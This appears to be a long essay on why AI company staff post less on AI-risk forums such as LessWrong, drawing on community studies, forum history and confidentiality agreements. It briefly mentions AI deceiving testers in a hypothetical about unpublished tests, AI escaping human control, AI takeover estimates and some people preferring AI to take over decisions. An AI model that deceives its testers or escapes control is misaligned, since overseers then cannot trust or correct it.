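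A new job takes up time, which should reduce both kinds of activity, but the larger fall in reputation-building activity suggests that many members had been posting partly to impress employers and had less need to do so once hired. Some may have posted unusually often while job hunting and then gone back to normal, but that would also mean they had been posting for their careers.

Aspiring AI researchers may post on debate forums for similar reasons. If so, some would stop posting just as they became builders, with their opinions unchanged. Neither disagreement nor a decline in the forum would have caused them to leave.

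The effect on the balance of opinion could still be small. Suppose builders write 10 of every 100 posts on a forum and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, while everyone else puts it at 50%. The average estimate, weighted by posts, is 47%. It rises to 47.7% if the builders post 23.7% less, and to 50% if they stop posting.

Forums may find it easier to attract new contributors than to win back old ones. In *Help Converts Newcomers, Not Veterans*, Strahringer, Prüß and Riemer (2026) studied whether people who receive help on Stack Overflow become more engaged in return. They found this effect among newcomers but not among veterans.

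### Developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal

Developers who worked on Facebook's open-source projects in 2018 arguably had to take a moral position to stay, which nobody on Stack Overflow had to do. Anyone may use and improve open-source code, and outsiders often contribute to projects that a company has started. That March, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. One developer compared Facebook's software to blood diamonds, since the product was good but its funding was not.

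Zheng and Wang (2025), in *Blood diamonds?*, studied how developers reacted, using records from GitHub, the largest site for such projects. They matched Facebook's projects with similar ones from Google, Apple, Amazon and Twitter, and then matched the developers, producing a sample of 4,294 paired developers. After the scandal, engagement with Facebook's projects fell by 14.5%. Developers were more likely to disengage if they had more comparable projects to move to, and less likely if they had closer social ties to other contributors. Those who kept working on Facebook's projects contributed more than before.

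Zheng and Wang attribute the increase to cognitive dissonance. A developer who dislikes what Facebook did but keeps working on its software can ease the conflict by deciding that the project is especially worthwhile, and then work harder on it. They cite laboratory evidence for this, including a 1959 experiment in which people rated a boring group more highly after an embarrassing initiation. They also cite Festinger's study of a flying saucer group, but archival records have since contradicted the published account.

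Evaporative cooling could produce the same pattern. Suppose that five developers make two contributions a month and five make ten, for an average of six. If four of the less active ones leave, the average among the rest rises to almost nine, though nobody is working harder. This simple version does not fully explain the pattern, because Zheng and Wang report that the continuing developers themselves did more. But people whose interest in a project is already growing are the most likely to stay through a scandal, so the stayers' contributions would rise even if the scandal had not affected their motivation. The stayers may also have picked up work that the leavers dropped.

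To test their explanation further, Zheng and Wang predicted that the increase would be largest among stayers who had many other projects to choose from, because someone who could easily have left has more to justify. They found this pattern, but selection would also produce it, since a developer who stays despite having many alternatives probably liked the project a great deal to begin with. As with the failed prophecies, researchers could separate the two explanations only if they knew what the developers had thought of the projects beforehand.

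### When everything ran through one person

A community can also suffer badly from losing a single member. Volunteers maintain Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, and its users report faults through a public tracking system. *The Rise and Fall of a Central Contributor* (Zanetti, Scholtes and colleagues, 2013) examines this system's records from January 2002 to April 2012, which cover about 140,000 fault reports and 36,555 users.

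The researchers worked out who dealt with whom by tracking when a volunteer assigned someone a fault to handle or added someone to the list of people who should hear about it. Either action suggested that the volunteer knew what the other person was good at. From about 150,000 such actions, they mapped the community's connections for every 30-day period and measured how much those connections ran through a single member.

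One contributor gradually came to handle most of the communication between the others. The community dealt with faults better while this person was active, but the contributor left unexpectedly when the community depended on them most. The network became less cohesive for a while. The members reorganised, but they remained slower and less effective at handling faults. Three long-standing members confirmed this general account in interviews.

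Gentoo is one project with no comparison group, so other changes there may have contributed to the decline. The loss was also so damaging partly because the community had let one person become indispensable. Losing an equally skilled programmer who worked alone on one part of the system would have done much less damage.

On a debate forum, the members in that position might be moderators, or people who know which researcher can answer which question. Few builders are likely to have such a role, but one who regularly explains how current models are trained could leave a similar gap.

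### How far the comparison with a risk forum goes

All of these studies concern how much people contribute or how good their contributions are. None measured whether people who left held different opinions on a disputed question from those who stayed. Zheng and Wang come closest, because a developer's decision to leave Facebook's projects probably reflected an opinion of the company. But their evidence is a record of work, and some developers who stayed may have disapproved of Facebook as strongly as those who left.

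The findings about participation apply best to AI builders. People post less when they find a job and need a reputation less, and they leave more readily when they have other places to go. None of this depends on programming, and AI company staff have both careers and alternatives. Social ties seem to keep people from leaving, as they did among Facebook's developers and, in Burtch and colleagues' results, on Stack Overflow. A builder with friends on a forum may therefore stay longer than one who only reads it.

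Ching's signal compression is harder to apply to AI builders on debate forums. A chatbot can imitate an expert answer about a programming language because the language has a public manual and millions of worked examples. But much of what a builder could add to a debate about AI risk, such as how an unreleased model behaves in testing, is not public. Chatbots can imitate the general arguments much more easily, so the forum's essayists may have the most reason to feel that their effort no longer stands out.

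The findings about quality are the least applicable to debate forums, because programmers have an independent check. Someone who copies an answer from Stack Overflow can run the code and see whether it works, so users would soon complain if the site lost its experts. Forum members have no such test for an argument about whether advanced AI will escape human control. They judge it by reading and voting, and the voters are the people who stayed. If departures shifted the members' opinions, they would also shift the standard by which members judge quality, so the average score of a post could stay the same or rise while the arguments got worse.

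## Did the early AI risk forums lose the people who went on to build?

LessWrong lost many of its leading writers around 2013, but few of the best-known ones left to build AI. They mostly went to MIRI, CFAR or their own blogs, and most of today's AI companies did not yet exist. The clearest examples of people who argued about AI risk and then built AI are from earlier, and some of them came from outside the forums.

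### From SL4 to LessWrong

Around 2001, Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, set up SL4, a mailing list for people who expected technology to transform human life. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he found the other members' reasoning frustrating, tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (a rule for updating beliefs on evidence), and went largely quiet to work on AI safety. He made less progress than he had hoped and needed more people, so he returned to public writing to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research required. He planned to concentrate on research again once the community could sustain itself.

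Some SL4 members had their own technical proposals. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to make AI safe through supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards. Yudkowsky objected that these methods had a general flaw. Hibbard replied in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that Yudkowsky had not shown the flaw to be general. He also sent the message to two transhumanist lists and a list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the debate was already spread over several venues.

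Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Their debate there about how suddenly AI might surpass people later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's posts on the blog became LessWrong's founding material, and some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4.

### Shane Legg

Shane Legg argued about AI risk online before co-founding DeepMind. He finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008 and received a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. In 2009 he criticised the institute's strategy on his blog, in a passage later quoted in the LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*. It seemed to Legg that the institute considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming for a provably correct design, could be safe. He thought that betting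 on a single project would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organisation to back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the priority would be making its design as safe as possible.

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, according to the online biography *Shane Legg*, and the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. He kept writing about AI in public after founding DeepMind. He had been reviewing his predictions on his blog every year, including in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* at the end of 2009, and he posted another review on 31 December 2011. In a June 2011 interview for LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about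 a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate.

More recently, Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, as did Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2023 he discussed how to build AGI safely in an on-stage conversation with the head of TED, *The transformative potential of AGI* (Legg and Anderson, 2023).

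Legg's career is therefore weak evidence that people stop talking about AI risk once they start building. He made his best-known early arguments on his own blog, so his silence on LessWrong would not show that the site had lost a regular contributor. But his blog post criticised a rival strategy in enough detail for its supporters to answer, and a signature on a short statement gives them much less to respond to.

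### The researchers who answered Kruel

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who posted as XiXiDu, interviewed Legg in 2011. He was asking AI researchers about the risks and published their answers on the site. In his standard email, reproduced in LessWrong's *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, he wrote that he wanted to learn how academics saw AGI and its possible dangers.

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* lists 37 experts. Of the 27 who gave detailed forecasts, 23 were AI researchers, and 10 of those worked on AGI. Twenty people gave a full set of dates for when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median estimates were a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070.

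Most of the researchers Kruel questioned seem to have found human extinction implausible. Pat Hayes put the probability at zero and called the idea "ludicrous". Brandon Rohrer put it below 1%, and Peter Gacs near 1%. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" kept some of them around. Kruel had asked about the consequences of "badly done" AI, which he defined as AGI that could modify itself and was not provably safe, so the low estimates did not depend on researchers building AI carefully.

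Researchers who did not argue on LessWrong were evidently willing to explain their views when a member asked. One interviewee, Eray Özkural, thanked Kruel in the comments and offered to answer more questions. He thought the Singularity Institute was useful for drawing attention to the ethical consequences of engineers' work, because most engineers took little interest in them. Another, Laurent Orseau, later joined DeepMind and wrote a 2016 paper with the LessWrong regular Stuart Armstrong on AI systems that people can safely interrupt.

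The interviews cannot show what researchers in general believed, because the published series includes only people who replied. Researchers who thought the subject silly may have ignored the email or been especially keen to answer it. But if the sceptics who replied had never been members of LessWrong, the site had not lost their views through departures, and Kruel brought those views to it for the first time.

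### Why LessWrong emptied

LessWrong's readership began to fall while Kruel was still publishing interviews. *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* records 52.2 million pageviews, or about 18,000 a day, with a general decline from early 2012. *LessWrong 2.0*, a December 2015 post by the user Vaniver, quotes a member who said only seven users had earned more than 100 karma in the previous month. It also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who had left to write elsewhere and thought the remaining members were "not a representative sample of anything".

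Histories of LessWrong disagree about what its founder, Yudkowsky, left to do. According to LessWrong's own account, MIRI had gained enough support for him to concentrate on research. According to the EA Forum's account, he turned mainly to writing fan fiction around 2013, while Alexander started his blog Slate Star Codex. The first account fits the 2015 comment that doers leave, but in the second, the two best-known writers kept writing elsewhere.

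Vaniver compared LessWrong to a booster rocket that had done its job and fallen away. The site had helped MIRI win funding and publicity, so Yudkowsky and a research team could now do the work itself. Vaniver also thought that people naturally outgrow reading about self-improvement. *LessWrong 2.0* also gave less flattering explanations. Writers had covered the obvious topics in rationality by about 2012, and nobody was sure what else belonged on the site. As writers posted less, the site attracted fewer readers, which led to still fewer posts.

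Vaniver asked many of the prominent writers who had left about the site's decline. All who replied were sorry that it had faded and were interested in returning together, and many had material they could prepare. This looks more like a coordination problem, in which each writer would have returned if the others had, than a judgment that discussion was a waste of time. The writers who did not reply may have felt differently.

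Some discussion had also moved offline as more members settled in the San Francisco Bay Area. A commenter under *LessWrong 2.0* had a list of half-finished ideas for posts but lived among people from the community, and could raise a topic at a party or when a housemate came downstairs. Writing an essay meant worrying about which section of the site it belonged in. Readers in other cities would not have heard these conversations.

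### Salamon's appeal and the relaunch

Vaniver leaned towards closing LessWrong to new posts and keeping it as an archive. Anna Salamon, in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, wanted to rebuild the shared conversation instead. She thought that on a single site, a post with enough votes would reliably get replies, and the community would object if anyone later wrote as though they had never seen the post.

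The members who replied to Salamon raised practical obstacles. Bloggers liked their independence, and one worried that search engines would rank LessWrong's copy of a post above the original. Nobody had clear authority over the site. One banned user kept creating fake accounts to vote down opponents, and moderators could delete comments and ban accounts but could not undo the votes. Traffic rose after Salamon's post, but by much less than it had fallen before.

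In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took over LessWrong and moved it to new software. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) explains that the site had relied on volunteers and now had full-time developers for the first time. The new team opened a public test version that September and asked Yudkowsky to publish his book *Inadequate Equilibria* there to attract readers.

*Data Analysis of LW*, by a member of the LessWrong team, found that by May 2019 the number of people posting each month had returned to about 75% of its earlier level, but commenting had not recovered. About as many new users posted each month as in the past, so the recovery in posting did not depend only on old members coming back. The typical post had doubled in length to about 1,000 words, and the analyst suspected that people now used Facebook and similar sites for some of what they once posted on LessWrong.

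The analyst could also see which logged-in users were reading the site. Many of the most important past contributors still visited but posted and commented much less.

LessWrong has since grown. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that almost twice as many people had visited that year as in previous years, and that visits and page views were up by about 65%. Submissions had more than tripled, but many broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. A Lightcone residency in November, which required its 41 writers to publish every day, produced almost 30% of that month's posts. None of these figures separates AI builders from other users, so they show that the site recovered but not whether builders returned.

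### Why individual writers stayed away

A writer with a successful website has a growing incentive to publish there. Gwern Branwen, comparing himself with Scott Alexander in a reply to sunwillrise, said that the more he invested in his site, the more sense it made to put everything in one place and build the site's reputation. Vaniver had earlier argued that the press could more safely link to Alexander's essays on a one-man blog than on LessWrong. Leaving a forum for these reasons has little to do with a writer's opinion of AI risk.

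Other writers disliked the harsh comments on LessWrong, and called them a huge drawback when Vaniver asked what it would take for them to write more there. The commenter they complained about most wrote no posts of his own. People who object to this culture argue that a commenter can question every premise with almost no effort, while the author must answer each time or look evasive. They sometimes describe this as a conflict between critics and "builders", but they use "builders" for anyone who offers ideas or runs projects, not for people who make AI.

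The complaint does not explain every departure. sunwillrise thought that Said Achmiz, one of the site's most persistent critics, was right about most of the problems he identified but had probably helped drive authors away. Branwen replied that his own absence had nothing to do with Achmiz's comments. If anything, he said, Achmiz had reduced his posting by helping to build Branwen's own website, which made writing there more attractive.

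Branwen also thought that LessWrong had narrowed. Readers of the old site would happily discuss psychology experiments or an obscure Russian drug, but as members came to expect powerful AI sooner, AI crowded out other subjects. He saw little point in submitting his eleven or so pages on cat psychology. In 2020 he had also started a separate Reddit forum for research on larger AI models, to avoid flooding LessWrong with technical papers. An administrator known as Ruby disputed part of this, replying that the team had worked to preserve the site's range, but so many people had arrived with an interest in AI that it became the dominant topic.

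LessWrong may have lost essayists with broad interests when its focus narrowed, but the change should have made the site more useful to people who work on AI. Harsh comments are a more likely reason for builders to stay away, since they discourage authors writing on any subject.

### The people the forums sent into AI

The forums have also supplied people to AI companies and safety organisations. Habryka's team created the Alignment Forum because the field's main ideas had mostly circulated in conversations with a few researchers. Lightcone estimates that in 2017, learning enough from public material to contribute took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all. By 2020, many people could make a start after 20 to 30 hours of reading. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote that year that the Alignment Forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

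Open Philanthropy surveyed people whose work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks it considered promising, and asked what had helped them enter the field or do better work. About 350 people responded in 2023. Among their four most important influences, about 125 listed the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, about 90 listed university groups, about 45 listed Yudkowsky's writing, and about 40 listed the rest of LessWrong. The respondents were all people Open Philanthropy already rated highly, and Eli Rose, who worked on its grants to Lightcone, doubted that the survey captured negative effects well. Even so, the survey suggests that LessWrong led a noticeable minority of people in the field into the work.

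Lightcone makes the bolder claim that LessWrong's ideas have clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of five AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). The claim comes from a fundraising appeal, and people can be influenced by a forum without posting on it. If the claim is right, the forums gained influential readers among these leaders while losing few regular writers to leadership roles.

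A forum that recruits people into a field can expect some of them to post less once they have jobs. Two people on sunwillrise's list fit this description better than Branwen does. Richard Ngo worked at OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, became a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. sunwillrise did not say when or why they became less active, and the reasons that current company staff give for posting less need separate evidence.

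### Does AI safety undervalue founders?

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, believes that the culture around AI safety puts off people who might start organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), he argued that researchers and prolific writers get more status than founders, and often better pay, so talented people who would rather build organisations go elsewhere. He also thought that the cautious, theoretical temperament that leads people to worry about AI differs from the one suited to raising money and launching products. He wanted funders to invite proposals for new organisations, and he wanted podcasts to interview more founders.

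Kidd acknowledged that he was a founder himself and had less evidence than he would have liked. His main evidence was that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. This gap may indicate a shortage of places, but it does not show that founders left because of their low status.

Habryka replied that the central examples of founders in AI safety were the people who had started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. He thought that the rapid growth of AI companies had been bad for the world, and that encouraging more people to join them was bad too. He also thought that the best organisations came from people who had written a lot and worked out their own understanding of the problem. Kidd had other founders in mind, such as those of MIRI and the AI evaluation groups METR and Apollo. He agreed that founders should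 test their ideas on other people, but did not think this required publishing research or writing on forums.

They also disagreed about the people MATS trains. Habryka claimed that half of recent participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd called this incorrect and pointed out that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. But he agreed that participants now probably spend much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than participants did three years earlier. MATS had repeatedly run strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people had taken much interest. Kidd thought the shift towards experiments was good. The shift also means that some new safety researchers may start work at AI companies without ever having taken part in the forums' arguments.

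## Why do AI company staff say they hold back from forum debate?

Some AI company staff have explained publicly why they post less on LessWrong than they otherwise would. The most detailed explanation comes from an Anthropic employee, speaking only for themselves, who cited being very busy, discussions that turn into campaigning, rudeness, the risk of being misunderstood, and confidentiality.

The employee was replying to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt had argued that research discussions on LessWrong should follow norms closer to those of ordinary research. He also wanted criticism of AI companies on the site to be less rude, though not necessarily less hostile.

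### An Anthropic employee's reasons

The employee called lack of time the most important factor, and one that LessWrong could not fix. The site makes it slightly worse by being public, because people waiting for the employee to finish something can see them commenting there instead.

Campaigning is a problem because the employee usually joins a thread to discuss a substantive point. Other users sometimes assume the point is right instead of debating it, and use the employee to press Anthropic to act on it. The employee found this especially frustrating when those users also assumed that all staff share an Anthropic "house belief", since the employee might disagree with that belief or be unsure about it.

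In one example, from a thread in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, someone from Anthropic came to answer questions about agreements that stop departing staff from criticising the company. Another user asked about unrelated commitments, including one on paying outsiders who find faults in its systems. A commenter thought the person from Anthropic had more or less invited this, but that company staff should be able to discuss one topic without taking questions on everything else. One participant also said part of the answer looked like "a straightforward lie". That is unpleasant to read about one's own comment, but if the accusation was correct, other readers needed to know.

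LessWrong members disagree about whether they should be campaigning. In a discussion of why Anthropic did not publish more of its safety research, one member asked whether this was the best use of their limited influence over the company. Another replied that LessWrong was mainly for discussion rather than for lobbying AI companies, and that people should ask about whatever made them curious. The first member thought it was bad to pretend that discussion doesn't affect anyone else.

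The employee said that rudeness often comes from users venting their frustration with AI developers or trying to shame them. It distracts from the subject and makes taking part tiring. The employee wished people would treat them like a normal person instead of "one of Anthropic's many faces", but accepted that some difference in treatment was reasonable.

The employee also worried that readers would draw conclusions that a comment does not support. Some might try to infer from its tone how optimistic Anthropic is about alignment, and others might search it for the worst-sounding quotations. The employee therefore writes defensively, and ended this comment with a list of things they did not believe. One "nightmare" was that readers would take a remark as reassurance about Anthropic and later feel badly misled. For example, if the employee agreed that the company should do something, readers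 might treat this as a soft promise to do it. Confidentiality makes questions about what Anthropic should or will do even harder to answer.

### Why busy people with different views may not be equally silent

A lack of time should deter people of all opinions, while hostility should mainly deter those who disagree with the forum, but the two are hard to separate in practice. The employee noted that being busy makes the other problems worse, because an upsetting or delicate exchange seems even less worthwhile to someone with little time.

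Suppose two employees each have an hour to spare, and each needs 20 minutes to write a comment and 10 minutes to check it for anything confidential or easy to misread. One agrees with most readers and needs only 10 minutes to deal with replies, for a total of 40 minutes. The other disagrees with most readers, gets many more objections and needs 45 minutes to answer them, for a total of 75. Only the first has time to post. The second could truthfully blame a lack of time, but would have posted if answering the objections had taken 30 minutes. With two hours each, both would have posted.

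Beliefs about AI can also affect how much people value their time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the time it takes to write papers as a huge deterrent for safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. If forum posts deter them in the same way, and if they are also among the most worried about AI, a lack of time would keep worried people out of the debate, which would partly offset the loss of dissenters.

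Saying you are busy can also be a polite excuse. The Anthropic employee probably meant it, since someone making a polite excuse would be unlikely to also call some readers rude. Other staff may say only that they are busy, or give no reason. Those who explain themselves on LessWrong have not given up on it completely, and nearly all of them work on safety. People who left because they found the whole discussion foolish have little reason to return and explain why.

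### Staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, who posts as TurnTrout, gave harsher reasons for leaving. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* (2024), he wrote that LessWrong and parts of the community around it did not meet his standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health". He planned to keep copying his posts to LessWrong but, with a few exceptions, not to read or answer the comments, which had been a source of "anxious and/or irritated rumination". He had mostly stopped commenting that year.

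Turner also disagreed with the forum about AI. On his website, he recalled criticising the loose analogies that he thinks run through the community's arguments about AI risk. One such analogy compares AI training with evolution, which produced humans who want things other than spreading their genes. Turner wanted to know what mechanism the two processes share that would make evolution informative about AI training. He offered $50 to anyone who found an analogy in his own recent posts that no shared mechanism could justify.

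Turner therefore resembles the members whose departure drives evaporative cooling, dissenters who leave because they find the group unpleasant. He intended to keep copying his posts to LessWrong, so its readers kept access to his views and lost mainly the chance to see him answer objections. He has since commented there occasionally, including on the analogy with evolution, although he writes in his profile that he does not use LessWrong much any more.

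Turner has also described how people who criticise powerful members of a small community can lose funding, job opportunities and invitations to important events. Junior researchers may also worry that moderators will hold the criticism against their future work. He was discussing complaints of personal mistreatment, not opinions on AI. But in AI safety the same few people are often colleagues, funders and readers, so a junior employee might also hesitate to argue with them about technical questions.

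People who dislike LessWrong's culture do not all want the same changes. No77e observed in *No77e's Shortform* that Turner and janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had both recently stopped posting there directly, although their ideas of good argument clash. Each seemed to think that people of the opposite type dominated the site. When people at both ends leave, the range of opinion can narrow even if the average stays the same.

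People who are very worried about AI can also find a forum unwelcoming. An AI safety executive in the San Francisco Bay Area, who put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, explained why their social circle mostly avoids the EA Forum. The executive found many of its users poorly informed. They wanted to discuss what follows from the circle's basic beliefs about AI rather than argue over them, and thought LessWrong was a much better place for that. The executive also expected hostility on the EA Forum for being moderately influential. As evidence, they suggested looking up how much prominent members of the circle had commented several years earlier, but gave no figures.

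Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described a different obstacle in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He agreed with the argument that AI systems will pursue certain intermediate aims because these help with almost any goal, but added that well-aligned systems would do so too. He said he could not engage in that conversation with Yudkowsky's case for expecting catastrophe. He called it "a very deep worldview" and began to describe the difficulty of arguing against only one part. A forum comment has even less room than a long interview, so a builder who leaves such a case unanswered may still disagree with it.

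Heated discussion does not put everyone off. In *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, a dialogue between habryka and Gabriel Alfour, habryka recalled an argument under a post about OpenAI. He remembered that the post's author was glad it had happened in public and did not want the comments removed. Alfour had mainly objected to the insults, and recalled that the people who wrote them edited them out after thinking it over, evidently without dropping their criticism.

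### What might bring them back?

The Anthropic employee suggested that LessWrong users spend longer on the substance of a question before turning to what Anthropic should do about it. Users who want to argue against what they take to be the company's view could say that many staff seem to believe it, then explain why it is wrong. They could also keep their advocacy separate from the argument, for example by adding that if they are right, Anthropic is making a mistake.

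The employee agreed with Greenblatt about rudeness and said Greenblatt's own criticism of Anthropic was often useful and never rude. Greenblatt had suggested, as one example, that people with a criticism of someone's research should typically contact the author privately, but the employee preferred that they simply post a comment. For research discussions, the employee wanted norms like those of Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow.

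Another user replied that these changes would help a little, but that the simplest and strongest remedy was for Anthropic's leaders to answer general criticism in one designated place. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could open comments on his blog and engage with them properly, or the leaders could hold a question session on LessWrong every three months. Off-topic criticism could then be sent there, and the user would support keeping other threads on topic. The user argued that until Anthropic reliably answered criticism somewhere, including the most important objections, it would keep appearing in other discussions.

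The proposal would put the questions to people with the authority to answer them. Amodei can commit Anthropic to a policy, while a researcher who tries to explain one risks creating the false promise the Anthropic employee feared. But leaders are busy too, and their words have larger legal and commercial consequences. If they answered evasively, critics would have a new grievance to raise with the next employee who posted.

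More polite debate would not solve every problem either. One reader of a post that collected evidence against Anthropic thought it was meant more to lower trust in the company than to understand it, for example because it left out the possibility that the company's leaders had simply changed their minds. Another commenter warned that careless criticism created "a miasma of distrust" between Anthropic and LessWrong, but admitted that demanding more care makes criticism harder, since critics then have to justify themselves. Critics have limited time, so a rule that encouraged company staff to post could silence some of the critics they would have answered.

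### The case for shaming AI company staff

Some critics do not want AI company staff to feel comfortable. They argue that if building more capable AI endangers everyone, the people who build it should lose others' respect, as they would for doing other harmful work. Fewer talented people might then take the jobs. Agrippa argued in *Agrippa's Shortform* on the EA Forum that capabilities work should carry low status.

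Some critics doubt that safety staff deserve an exemption for their potential to make their employers more careful. One participant in the same discussion drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning researcher there could have done to reduce the nuclear danger. *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a 2025 EA Forum post, goes further. It argues that one effective altruist cannot influence a company of a thousand people that has duties to investors and is caught in a race. The post concludes that the employee should quit, because the company will change the employee instead.

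In another LessWrong exchange, one user made the milder argument that people who devote their working lives to a company are obliged to find out whether it is doing serious harm, and should object if, for instance, its leaders lobby against regulation. This user did not think that all Anthropic employees were bad people, and thought some of their research might be very helpful. The other participant disputed the premise, saying it was probably good that Anthropic had made AI more capable and that staff pressure to stop would probably have made the world worse.

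One opponent of shaming, replying to Agrippa, credited safety staff with setting up the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and thought ostracising them would be "a huge error". Another participant doubted ostracism could work, because far more people work on capabilities than on safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to the 2025 post, called its advice at least overstated and probably harmful if readers took it literally.

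Who is right depends on whether safety staff change what their companies do, which outsiders can rarely see. Another weakness of shaming people on a forum is that it mostly reaches those who read it. Disapproval from LessWrong members may hurt a safety researcher with friends there a lot, but it doesn't affect a capabilities researcher who never visits the site. The Anthropic employee thought it valid to shame people for harmful work, but wanted critics to keep it apart from scientific discussion and perhaps do it on X instead.

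### "Doomer" as an insult

Capabilities researchers rarely publish explanations like the Anthropic employee's. Some have spoken privately to Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about the people building AI in San Francisco. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in June 2026, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that people who oppose slowing AI down had turned "doomer" into something like a slur.

Qureshi describes the label as the lowest-status one in Silicon Valley. It suggests a passive pessimist who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. Status goes instead to founders who build something disruptive and boast about it, such as the founders of Mechanize, a startup that promises to automate all human labour. Sun thought the main effect was on young people, who might choose capabilities work over safety because caution looked low-status. She also thought the word had been a very effective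 insult in Washington. Technical safety research seemed less affected, partly because prominent scientists such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had warned of the risks.

Sun was discussing careers and policy, not forum posts. Still, a capabilities researcher who argued about extinction on LessWrong under their own name might expect colleagues to apply the label to them and LessWrong users to criticise their job. Fear of the label would mainly silence capabilities researchers who are worried, so builders as a group would look less worried than they are.

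Researchers at the leading AI companies were more open when Sun promised not to quote them by name. She asked them what advice they would give an average 17-year-old. Almost all had no idea, and many called it a scary time in which few jobs might be left. Sun also heard a few prominent people in AI say they did not care whether humans stay in control, or even that they would prefer AI to take over most decisions. One worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge. She did not think such opinions were common inside AI companies. Because she has not identified the people who hold them, forum members cannot question those people about their views.

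## What are builders not free to say?

AI company staff who have the time and desire to argue in public still face limits they did not choose. Employees who sign a confidentiality agreement promise not to reveal information the company has not published, such as a model's design or test results. Those who sign a non-disparagement agreement promise not to criticise the company, even using facts that are already public. Many companies also require staff to get permission before talking to journalists or appearing on podcasts. Some staff stay quiet even when no rule forbids what they want to say, because they fear losing their jobs or influence.

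| Constraint | Whom it binds | What it keeps out of public debate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Current staff and usually former staff | Unpublished facts, whether good or bad for the company |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Mainly former staff who signed on leaving | Criticism of the company |
| Media permission | Current staff | Unapproved remarks in the press and on podcasts |
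| Fear of dismissal or lost influence | Mainly current staff | Whatever the speaker expects managers to resent |

Suppose a safety researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement has seen unpublished tests in which a new model deceived its testers. The researcher can say they are worried but not why. A former colleague who signed a non-disparagement agreement can explain in general terms how models come to deceive people, but cannot say that the company is handling the problem badly.

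### The agreements of 2024

When Daniel Kokotajlo left his governance job at OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories said their confidentiality agreements were so broad that they could not say what worried them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

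The signatories gave few details. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint to the *New York Times*, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of detail, but readers had no way to tell whether the signatories were withholding strong evidence or had none. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial. It also said it was removing some of the harsher exit terms, and it set up a hotline for raising concerns anonymously.

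That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) about another obstacle, a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

The same year, Habryka claimed, citing private information, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Secrecy makes such agreements more misleading, because outsiders may take former employees' silence to mean they have no complaints. Habryka knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

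An Anthropic cofounder answered that the company had never tied these agreements to vested equity. It had included standard non-disparagement terms in the severance agreements it offered some departing staff, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed was now free to say so, and the company promised not to enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. The promise did not mention other kinds of criticism, such as complaints about lobbying.

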